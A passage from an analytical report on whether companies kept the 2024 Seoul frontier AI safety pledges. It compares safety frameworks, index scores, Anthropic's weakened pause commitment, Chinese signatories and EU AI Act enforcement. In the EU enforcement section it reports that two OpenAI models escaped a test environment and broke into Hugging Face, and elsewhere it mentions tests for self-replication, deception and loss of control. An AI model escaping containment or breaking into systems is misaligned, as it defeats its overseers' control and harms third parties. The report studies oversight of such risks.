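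The companies' thresholds for biological weapons are more alike than the Seoul text required. G42's covers a model that would enable someone with only introductory biology to develop a weapon. Anthropic's, in the version METR examined, covered significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's covers meaningful help to novices in creating a known threat, and Magic's includes a model that enables a non-expert to synthesise a pandemic agent.

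This modestly supports the assurance argument, because a company in California can read G42's framework and understand roughly what would worry G42. But the company still can't tell how G42 would measure the help a model gives, or how much help would be too much. Agreement among a few companies on one type of weapon is also well short of a common standard.

Stelling and colleagues applied a more demanding standard, the 65 criteria on which the median framework scored 18%. Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The researchers checked each of the twelve frameworks for wording that met each criterion, making 780 judgements in all. For each judgement, they published a score, the supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can dispute individual scores.

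The low scores are unsurprising, because the criteria come from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. But some of the gaps don't depend on the science of AI, since a company can hire an auditor without knowing how to measure a model's ability to help build a weapon. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a post resembling an executive risk officer.

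All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Companies tend to write that a risk must not be "severe" or must be "acceptable", without giving a measurable condition for either. Commitment II asks for thresholds at which risks would be intolerable, so the firms are weak on a central part of what they promised. Most also scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified.

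The scores cover only what companies wrote, so a careless company with a good policy writer might score higher than a careful one that writes little.

### How companies kept an earlier promise

An earlier pledge, the White House commitments of 2023, offers some evidence of what companies do after signing. Wang and colleagues examined its sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. Ten of the sixteen also signed in Seoul.

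The researchers broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company hired outsiders to attack its models or reported the models' limitations. A company scored a point on an indicator if the researchers found public evidence from the company itself, dated by the end of 2024, that it had done what it promised. They did not use press reports or leaks.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that had signed earlier tended to score higher. The six highest scorers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, each with at least 60%. They were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, and all six have published Seoul frameworks.

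Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their voluntary pledges to the White House and, on average, found public evidence for barely half of what each had pledged. Nearly all sixteen are American, so follow-through is patchy in the United States too.

Companies scored lowest on protecting the weights of unreleased models, which the Seoul signatories also promised to do. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. A zero did not prove that a company had left its weights exposed, because the White House pledge did not generally require companies to publish evidence. A company may also have good reason not to reveal its defences to potential thieves.

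Five of those eleven companies also signed in Seoul: Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta and NVIDIA. IBM and Inflection AI have not published frameworks. Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA have, and by December 2025 METR had found measures for securing weights in all three frameworks. At the end of 2024, researchers could find no public evidence on weight security for any of these three companies.

This is probably the clearest sign that the Seoul pledges added to what companies had already promised, though the companies may have changed only what they disclosed. Outsiders can now hold the companies to a statement, but they still can't check who has access to the model weights.

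### Signatories and companies that never signed

A comparison with companies that never signed would show more about the pledge's effect. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index makes one possible, because it covers seven signatories and two large Chinese developers that did not sign. The institute gathered public evidence and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine returned. Seven experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, with each expert covering areas they knew well. The grades follow the American university scale, from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

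The table also gives the overall scores from the previous edition (the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, 2025) and the summer grades for risk assessment, which are meant to cover the tests companies ran rather than those they promised.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Risk assessment, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
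| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | F | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | F | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D- | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | not graded | 0.33 |

The seven signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories 0.67. Most of the difference comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and without them the signatories' average falls to about 0.80. Those three had frameworks before Seoul, so the difference is weak evidence that the pledge had an effect.

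The closest comparison between signatories and non-signatories is among four companies without a published framework, and in this small group signing made no visible difference. Z.ai (which scored 0.88) and Mistral (0.33) signed, while Alibaba Cloud (0.87) and DeepSeek (0.47) did not. All four received an F for risk assessment.

Publishing a framework didn't guarantee a good score either. xAI signed and published, but it scored lower than Alibaba Cloud, which did neither. The panel found that xAI hadn't defined who had authority over decisions about its thresholds and had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision. The previous December, METR had found that xAI's framework included a condition for halting deployment. Both findings can be right, because a company can write that it will halt deployment without deciding who would give the order.

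Part of the signatories' advantage is circular, because the index gives companies credit for signing in Seoul. Signing is one of ten indicators in its area, and each area counts for a sixth of the overall score. The experts chose their own weights within each area, but if they had weighted the indicators equally, full marks for signing would have added up to 0.07 to the total, compared with Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud. Some experts also gave companies without frameworks a little credit in another area for signing relevant safety commitments.

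Nine companies are too few to show whether signing affected their scores. Six of the 36 possible pairs of companies average 0.67 or less, so a gap this large between two non-signatories and the other seven would turn up about one time in six even if signing had nothing to do with the scores.

Including more companies would reduce the role of chance but not remove the other problems. Companies chose whether to sign, and one that already cares about safety has more reason to do so. Both non-signatories are Chinese, so the comparison can't separate the effect of not signing from other differences between Chinese and American companies. Z.ai is the only Chinese signatory in the index.

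Zhang and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the seventeen companies that first signed the Chinese industry commitments in December 2024, so their behavior can't show how a company acts without a pledge. The Future of Life Institute says the three Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect regulation in China, which applies to them whether or not they signed in Seoul.

Changes in scores over time do not help much in judging the effect of signing. Between the two editions, Z.ai's score fell by 0.24, more than Alibaba Cloud's fall of 0.11 but less than DeepSeek's 0.55. The institute had also added two indicators and a reviewer, so some of these falls may come from changes in the index rather than in the companies. A proper test would need scores from before May 2024, both for companies that went on to sign and for similar ones that refused.

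The index supports a narrower conclusion, that whether a company had signed in Seoul was very little help to anyone choosing an AI supplier in June 2026. Whether it had published a framework was a better guide, since the four highest-scoring companies had all done so, but xAI shows that this could mislead too.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A pledge could also help by keeping companies from abandoning promises they have already made. This would be valuable even for the three companies that had frameworks before Seoul, but a count of new documents would not measure it.

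Anthropic is the best test, because it had the oldest framework and the highest scores. According to METR, it adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the summit, and version 3.0 in February 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. The Future of Life Institute reports that version 3.0 moved towards a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.

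The institute's panel still gave Anthropic the best grade for its safety framework, a B-, and credited the new policy with detailed thresholds, a responsible officer and outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. But Anthropic gave up its promise to pause on its own, the commitment most likely to cost it money. One reviewer thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

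The change may have broken the Seoul commitments, depending on how two provisions are read together. Commitment IV is the promise to stop, and in AGORA's copy of the text it makes no exception for a company whose rivals are going ahead. Another clause lets companies change their approaches if they publish their reasons.

On a generous reading, Anthropic did what the text allows. It published a new version that anyone can compare with the old one, and the new condition makes the role of competition plain. The clause allowing changes covers every commitment, including IV, and doesn't require changes to make a promise stricter.

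A stricter reading seems closer to the clause's purpose. The signatories wanted flexibility because the science was young, and a better test for dangerous capabilities would be a scientific reason to change a threshold. A rival's decision to release a model isn't a discovery about risk, and it doesn't make Anthropic's own model safer. If Anthropic deployed a model above its threshold because a competitor had done the same, it would be breaking commitment IV, and the decision would be hard to describe as an evolved approach.

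Adopting version 3.0 therefore probably complied with the text of the Seoul commitments, but acting on its weaker promise might breach them, and nobody has the authority to decide whether it would. Either way, the commitments did not hold the large signatory that the index rated most safety-conscious to its strongest promise for even two years. They may have delayed the change, but there is no way to know.

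Within two months of SB 53 taking effect, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. The timing fits the worry that fining companies for breaking their own frameworks encourages them to remove their most demanding promises, but competition would explain the change just as well.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, and the institute's panel judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. In December 2025, before Anthropic's change, METR counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment. That count may now give too favourable an impression.

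A serious argument for making a pause conditional is that if Anthropic stopped while its rivals carried on, it could lose customers and influence without making the public much safer. The frontier would also lose its most careful developer. Delaying alone also brought the worst payoff in the earlier assurance game.

But conditional promises give rivals much less assurance. If company A promises to pause if B does, and B promises to pause if A does, both can release dangerous models on the same day and truthfully say they kept their word. With unconditional promises, both would have broken their word, and their staff, customers and governments would have had a definite breach to complain about.

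This makes companies abroad more important than they were when the firms signed. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but the institute notes that every such call depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. For that to work, an American company would need to know at what point its Chinese rivals would stop, and none of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework that specifies this.

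## Chinese firms as the hardest test

China is the best place to test whether pledges can reach companies that Western laws cannot. Congress can bind the eleven American signatories, and the EU can bind Mistral. Western governments can also set conditions on Chinese models used in their own countries, but they cannot decide what Zhipu trains in Beijing, how it tests its models or whether it releases them. When Zhipu signed in May 2024, the American and Chinese governments had no agreement on frontier AI that might have governed those decisions.

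Those decisions affect people outside China because many leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. If the safeguards on such a model turn out to be weak, the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

The Chinese government can bind these companies and already regulates them closely. The Seoul pledge therefore achieved something in China only if it got companies to do more about severe risks than the government required.

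### How three Chinese companies came to sign

According to Singer, the drafters approached Chinese companies in the run-up to the summit, once they realised the pledge would need support from the world's second AI power. The only one to sign was Zhipu, then a start-up with the third-largest market share among Chinese companies selling language models to businesses. Singer doesn't explain why the others stayed out, but he warns against assuming that they weren't interested.

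The thresholds may have put them off. Singer suggests that red lines, limits a company promises not to cross, could look too restrictive in China when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. He offers this to explain why a later Chinese pledge had no red lines, but it would also explain some reluctance to sign in Seoul. Alibaba had been one of the crackdown's main targets and had little reason to act before its government did.

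MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list in February 2025. Two months earlier, they and Zhipu had signed the Chinese industry commitments, a domestic pledge with seventeen initial signatories. Perhaps MiniMax and 01.AI felt safer signing a foreign text after signing an officially approved one at home, although the order could be a coincidence.

Singer had hoped many more of the seventeen would sign the Seoul text in time for the Paris summit. Of the sixteen that had not yet signed it, only these two did. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei signed only the Chinese text.

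### What became of the three

In late 2025, METR listed all three as signatories without a safety framework, and none appears to have published one by December 2026.

01.AI joined the Seoul list a month after it gave up developing frontier models, which were the pledge's main subject. Its founder, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, said in January 2025 that the company would no longer pursue the very largest models, and it turned to business software built partly on DeepSeek's models.

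MiniMax is still a serious developer. It listed in Hong Kong and then, like Zhipu, began preparing to list on the Chinese mainland as well. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) explains that both companies need the money for computing power, training and expansion abroad.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has come closest to the frontier. In August 2026 it released GLM-5.3, which it says beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark (Semafor, *New Chinese model adds to AI competition*, 2026). Z.ai also credits its GLM models with finding more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

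The Seoul text covers only models that match the most advanced ones. Z.ai could once have argued that it had none, but that argument no longer works for hacking, the risk that worries governments most about its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai could still try the argument on general knowledge. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts the model well below the leaders there, with 42.3% on a hard exam called Humanity's Last Exam.

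Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, the same article reports. From outside, this looks much like keeping the promise to stop in commitment IV. But Z.ai has published no threshold, so nobody outside the company can tell what level of hacking ability caused the delay or what had to change before it ended.

Whatever Z.ai changed may not have been enough. According to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026), Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and said that its safeguards were weak and that people could easily use it to generate harmful content. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open-weight rivals look dangerous, so its verdict deserves some skepticism.

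Z.ai also had reasons for caution unrelated to Seoul. A month before the release, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models, while Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, argued publicly that security comes from openness (Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). A company making that argument would not want its next open model to cause trouble.

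Moonshot, another Chinese developer, offers a rough comparison. It did not sign the Seoul pledge, and by July 2025 it had not joined the Chinese industry commitments either. In October 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, reported that Moonshot had also curbed cyber offence in Kimi. If Moonshot took steps against misuse for hacking without signing in Seoul, the pledge is probably not the main reason Z.ai did.

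### A Chinese text without red lines

The Chinese industry commitments came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that China's industry ministry guides. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same ministry, announced them. Singer argues that this backing gives the commitments particular weight because industry initiatives in China usually follow the government's priorities. The Seoul text had no comparable backing from a Chinese ministry.

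The six commitments in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) overlap with the Seoul text on testing and transparency but differ on what happens when a model is too dangerous.

| | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | British and South Korean governments | Industry alliance and CAICT |
| Testing | Red-teaming and assessment of severe risks | Red-teaming before a release or update, with a focus on general abilities and uses such as healthcare, finance and law |
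| Limits on risk | Thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| If safeguards fail | No development or deployment | No promise |
| Publication | Safety framework by February 2025 | Safety measures, capabilities and limitations, with no deadline |
| Security | Protection of unreleased weights | Protection against poisoned training data, encryption, penetration tests and a plan for incidents |
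| Open-source models | No specific promise | Appropriate safety measures |

The "baselines" are the nearest equivalent to Seoul's thresholds. A company could set one at the level where a model would help a novice make a pathogen, but it could also set one for the share of customer questions that a model answers wrongly. The text does not require a company to stop when a model falls below a baseline.

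In some respects the Chinese text is better suited to the companies that signed it. It covers open-source releases, which matter greatly for DeepSeek and Alibaba, and has more on securing data and infrastructure. A hospital that buys a Chinese model might well care more about these promises than about promises concerning pathogens.

The signatories include telecoms operators, phone-software and surveillance companies as well as AI laboratories, but Moonshot's absence is a large gap. Its Kimi K3 model fuelled an American debate about Chinese open-weight AI in July 2026, as *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes in its account of that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026).

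### The July 2025 disclosures and DeepSeek

The Chinese organisers followed up on their pledge. In March 2025 CAICT began collecting examples of how companies were carrying it out, and by July CAICT and the alliance had a website summarising 43 common practices. By then five more companies had joined (Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin), bringing the total to 22. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a report on that year's Shanghai conference, found the summaries relatively generic, with little about what any particular company did.

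The Chinese pledge was better set up to collect such examples, because the Seoul text doesn't assign that job to anyone. But a generic summary is much less useful to an outsider than a company's own framework. A list of practices that many companies share doesn't show when DeepSeek, for example, would refuse to release a model.

At the same conference, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research bodies that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, released a revised text. Its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) keeps the first five commitments almost unchanged and adds a seventh on international cooperation. The sixth now covers preventing the misuse of AI in high-risk situations, which could include weapons, although the text doesn't mention them. The December version asked companies to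 look for "uncontrollable elements" in systems such as AI agents, but the revision omits this phrase. The revision therefore puts more emphasis on people misusing AI and, if anything, less on AI escaping control.

DeepSeek's position in this second round is disputed. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called the company "conspicuously absent", which suggests that China's best-known developer had backed away from its promise. Zhang and colleagues also treat the revised text as signed, since they count the five newcomers as its signatories.

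The opposing view is that the July text was a plan for the organisers' next steps, and that nobody had yet asked companies to sign it. DeepSeek had just taken part in the disclosures about the original commitments, so it had hardly abandoned them. CAICT's announcement supports this view, since it presents the text as an initiative of the association's members, names no company signatories, and says CAICT will work with signatory companies on disclosure and testing.

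DeepSeek's absence was therefore probably not a retreat. But its part in the disclosures is weak evidence of safe conduct, since they contained so little about individual companies. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek had tested whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish the results, which would have been far more informative than anything on the website.

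### Whether Seoul's wording spread

Singer thinks the Seoul pledge directly inspired the Chinese industry commitments, because the two texts make similar promises and sometimes use identical language. He sees this as part of a pattern, since China also launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. He argues that an idea lasts longer in Chinese politics if people can trace it to Chinese roots. If he is right, the Seoul pledge, which three Chinese companies signed, helped produce a domestic pledge signed by twenty-two.

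Other evidence also suggests that Chinese officials borrow from abroad. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a newsletter's commentary on a Chinese report, observes that the report's writers, who work at CAICT, the industry alliance and two ministries, follow foreign AI governance closely. The commitments describe self-discipline as a way to earn the global community's trust, so their drafters evidently had foreign readers in mind.

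As a rough guide, at the invented average gain of 0.075 per signatory used earlier, the three Chinese companies that signed at Seoul would together contribute about 0.2 times as much as one fully observant company. The nineteen that signed only the Chinese pledge would add about 1.4 times as much as one such company. That 1.4 would count towards Seoul's effect only if the Chinese pledge would not have existed without Seoul, and even then it is a high estimate, because the Chinese pledge asks for less.

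A more serious problem is that the Chinese companies copied the least distinctive parts of the Seoul pledge. Red-teaming and telling the public what a model can and cannot do were already in the White House pledge of July 2023, so the drafters in Beijing could have taken them from there. The Seoul pledge's main additions were thresholds and a promise to stop if safeguards failed. The Chinese text omits the promise to stop and includes thresholds only as vague baselines.

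Thresholds did reach China by another route. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, and Concordia published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* for developers of general-purpose models. According to Zhang and colleagues, its "yellow lines" are early warnings and its "red lines" mark the point beyond which a risk is unacceptable. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before continuing, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release.

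A model crosses one of the framework's red lines for biology if it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. The framework pairs such limits with specific tests and also covers cyberattacks, manipulation, deception by AI systems, self-replication and AI research that runs without human control. An accompanying technical report assessed eighteen leading models. The framework and report are much closer to what the companies promised in Seoul than anything the three Chinese signatories have produced.

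But the laboratory did not sign in Seoul, so its framework isn't evidence that a signatory kept its word. The framework resembles ones that Western companies had already published, and AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory ran its evaluations with software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Published research and free tools may have done more than the Seoul signatures to bring thresholds to China. Z.ai and MiniMax, which did sign, also have one less excuse, because they could have adapted a Chinese framework instead of starting from nothing.

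### Companies that answer to Beijing

Chinese developers had compulsory duties before the Seoul summit. Under rules from August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must register its model and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues list what the company has to show, including that the model upholds "core socialist values", doesn't discriminate and respects individual rights. A national standard from April 2025 covers 31 categories of risk, from banned content to unfair commercial practices.

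These rules give the government more control over a release than either American state law does, but they mostly concern content. A model could pass by refusing to discuss forbidden politics and still give a novice useful help with malware. The pledge might have added the most on risks like this if the three companies had written frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute found in December 2025 that binding rules on labelling and incident reporting made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some indicators. In its next edition, the institute was more critical of what they did beyond the rules. It credited Z.ai with more transparency than its Chinese peers and with some safety research, but described leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". Z.ai's openness could be a result of signing in Seoul or the reason it was willing to sign.

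People at the 2026 Shanghai conference gave a similar account. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance and saw the existing rules as burdensome. Regulators still cared most about controlling information. If these companies act on safety mainly to comply with rules, they will write frameworks when Beijing tells them to, and a British list of signatories will make little difference.

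CAICT also tests models, and its results suggest that problems remained despite the law and the pledges. In July 2025 it assessed fifteen open-source coding models, including nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. When testers used more advanced tricks, the models refused less than 40% of the time.

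These results could have shown whether a company that had signed in Seoul did better than two that had not. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) points out that CAICT anonymised most of them and did not name the high-risk models. The companies and the state can still learn from such tests, but customers and foreign rivals learn only that at least one Chinese model is high risk.

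CAICT expanded its benchmark in February 2026 to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests planned for the first half of the year covered only part of the expanded benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Companies register to take part, so the testing is not a compulsory check before release.

### From Chinese pledges to Chinese rules

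In 2019 and 2020, the industry alliance's working groups, led by CAICT officials, made recommendations and drew up a self-discipline pledge. Singer writes that the recommendations became the foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which took effect in 2022 and 2023. So a Chinese company may have better reason than an American one to expect a voluntary commitment to become a rule.

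If the same thing happens with the 2024 commitments, Seoul's influence could still grow, most likely through TC260, the committee that writes China's main AI safety standards. In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one of its vice-chairs is Wei Kai of CAICT. Both come from the organizations behind the framework with red lines and the company pledge. The group's priorities so far include AI agents, safeguards and data security, but Concordia's list of them doesn't include thresholds for catastrophic risk.

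Chinese leaders now talk about such risks. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", as translated in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Two months later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warned that AI was beginning to improve itself and that people might fail to foresee or control where this led.

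Observers disagree about how much this has changed. Paul Triolo, who wrote another part of the Asia Society's account, saw a major shift in Chinese thinking since 2025 and a maturing network of institutions that could test advanced models. Graylin, at the same conference, found that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Both may be right, since Triolo was mainly describing research institutes and Graylin was mainly describing companies. Triolo also doubts that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has any legal power to demand early access to models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu.

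Zhang and colleagues want regulators to close the gap by requiring frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks. Such a rule would make Z.ai and MiniMax do what they promised in Seoul, and would also bind DeepSeek and Moonshot. If its drafters took the idea from the Seoul pledge, the rule would be the best evidence that the pledge mattered in China. So far, the pledge's terms have been adopted more widely in China than its obligations, and the companies' visible conduct fits the view that they answer mainly to their own government.

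### The Entity List

American policy has made it harder for the pledge to work in China. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, which bars American companies from exporting controlled goods or technology to listed foreign organisations without a licence. Zhipu had signed the pledge in Seoul eight months earlier, and its framework was due in less than a month. The department said Zhipu was helping to modernise China's military, but the company denies military ties.

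The listing can't explain why Zhipu published nothing, since a company needs no American technology to publish its thresholds on its website. MiniMax and 01.AI also missed the deadline. But the listing may have weakened the incentive to try. Zhipu was the only Chinese company willing to sign at the summit, and within a year it was on a sanctions list. The US government listed it for other reasons, but another Chinese company considering the pledge could reasonably conclude that signing would earn it no goodwill in Washington.

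Listings also hinder cooperation on safety. In March 2025 the Commerce Department listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which belongs to CnAISDA, the body meant to represent China in talks with foreign safety institutes. AI Frontiers notes that the list doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but the boundaries are unclear for technical AI work, so a listing is likely to discourage even permitted contact.

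Suppose an American laboratory has developed a private test for whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. It can publish the test, but that would help developers train their models to pass it and might help attackers. If it wants to share the test only with Zhipu's safety team, its lawyers have to work out whether the test counts as controlled technology. Many laboratories would drop the idea at that point, even if sharing the test might have been allowed.

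The list does much less to stop Americans from using Zhipu's models. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts open models, disclosed a cyber incident in which defenders used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after an American model refused to help. American engineers can therefore easily download a finished Zhipu model, but they have trouble helping the company make the next one safer before release.

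Chinese laboratories also say that American restrictions on computing power leave them less for safety testing, a complaint Graylin heard from several people in Shanghai. This is partly a convenient excuse, because a laboratory with more chips might use them all to build a stronger model, and writing a safety framework takes almost no computing power. But thorough tests of a large model can need a lot of it, and a company short of chips will be tempted to cut those tests first.

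Graylin heard the Chinese side ask most often for removal from sanctions and export-control lists. He suggests that Washington conditionally remove a few less sensitive companies as a trial, alongside shared tests and a common vocabulary for incidents. Sceptics reply that the United States would be making a real concession in return for goodwill. The two governments can at least discuss the proposal in their official talks on AI risk, which restarted in 2026, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

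A published framework would be an obvious request for Washington to make in exchange. Z.ai has already promised one, and outsiders could check it on the day it appeared. But the Commerce Department listed the company over alleged military ties, and a document about pathogens and cyberattacks would not address that allegation.

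## How far national laws reach foreign AI firms

Offering Z.ai relief from sanctions in return for a framework would use access to American technology to get what the pledge did not. Governments can use access to their own markets in the same way, so on paper a single legislature could have come close to doing what the Seoul pledge did. The European Union's AI Act covers any developer, from any country, that puts a model on the European market, so it would cover each of the twenty signatories that did so. It is less certain that the EU could enforce the Act against all twenty.

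### How the EU AI Act attaches to a foreign developer

The Act's duties on models begin when a developer places one on the EU market. Under Article 2, in AGORA's copy of the text, this applies wherever the developer is. Placing on the market means supplying a model in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even for free. A developer can do this by selling access online or by building the model into a chatbot that Europeans use. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also count uploading the weights to a public site. Zhipu can therefore come under the Act without an office or a paying customer in Europe.

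Article 2 reaches further for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. It covers a foreign provider if anyone uses the system's output in the EU, even if the provider never sold anything there. But the duties that resemble the Seoul commitments apply to models, so this wider clause adds little here.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the EU market. Friedl (2025) notes that other European laws, including the one on data protection, have the same requirement. The representative checks that the developer has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy, and answers the AI Office's questions. It must resign, and tell the office why, if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act. It does not have to pay the developer's fines. A developer of a free, open-source model needs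 no representative unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

A developer's duties also depend on whether its model poses systemic risk. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, respect copyright and summarise the training data, with some relief for open-source models. Only developers of models with systemic risk must also test for severe dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

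The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power than the threshold if its capabilities are comparable. This matters for foreign developers because a company short of chips may build a dangerous model without reaching the threshold.

The number of models above the threshold will probably grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. The forecast extrapolates trends in computing power, so it would be too high if developers found ways to build equally good models with less.

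The EU AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined up to €900 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Because the Act counts sales everywhere, a company can't lower its maximum fine by selling little in Europe, but it would lose less by leaving the European market if it sold little there.

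### What the Commission has been able to do since August 2026

The duties on models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted an amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, that postponed many of the Act's other rules but did not delay enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start in December 2027 or August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has merely bought itself time.

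That enforcement began on 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for a Chinese business newspaper, writes that the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a company to correct a problem or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, also describes a power to restrict a model's access to the market. A regulator in Europe can now decide that a model is too dangerous to offer, a decision the Seoul text left to the company alone. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

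The office may struggle to use these powers. Its model-evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the unit stayed that size and Kumar and Manning were right, each official would have three to nine models to oversee by the end of 2028.

An incident in July 2026 showed how little the office might know. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. The Commission has since opened complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on other developers' models, as well as a confidential channel for whistleblowers. These should make it somewhat less reliant on what AI companies publish.

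Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes a draft procedure under which the EU's AI Office would normally have five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The extra time would help most against foreign companies, which may hold the evidence on another continent and have little reason to send it quickly.

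### Who signed the EU code

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters of the EU code, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Eight of them had also signed in Seoul. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

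| EU code | Signatories of the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|
| Signed in full | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI |
| Did not sign | Meta, Inflection AI, Magic, NVIDIA, Naver, Samsung, G42, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

None of the seven Seoul signatories from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the European code. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek did not sign it either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Seoul list is therefore much more international than the European one, which is a fair argument for the reach of voluntary pledges.

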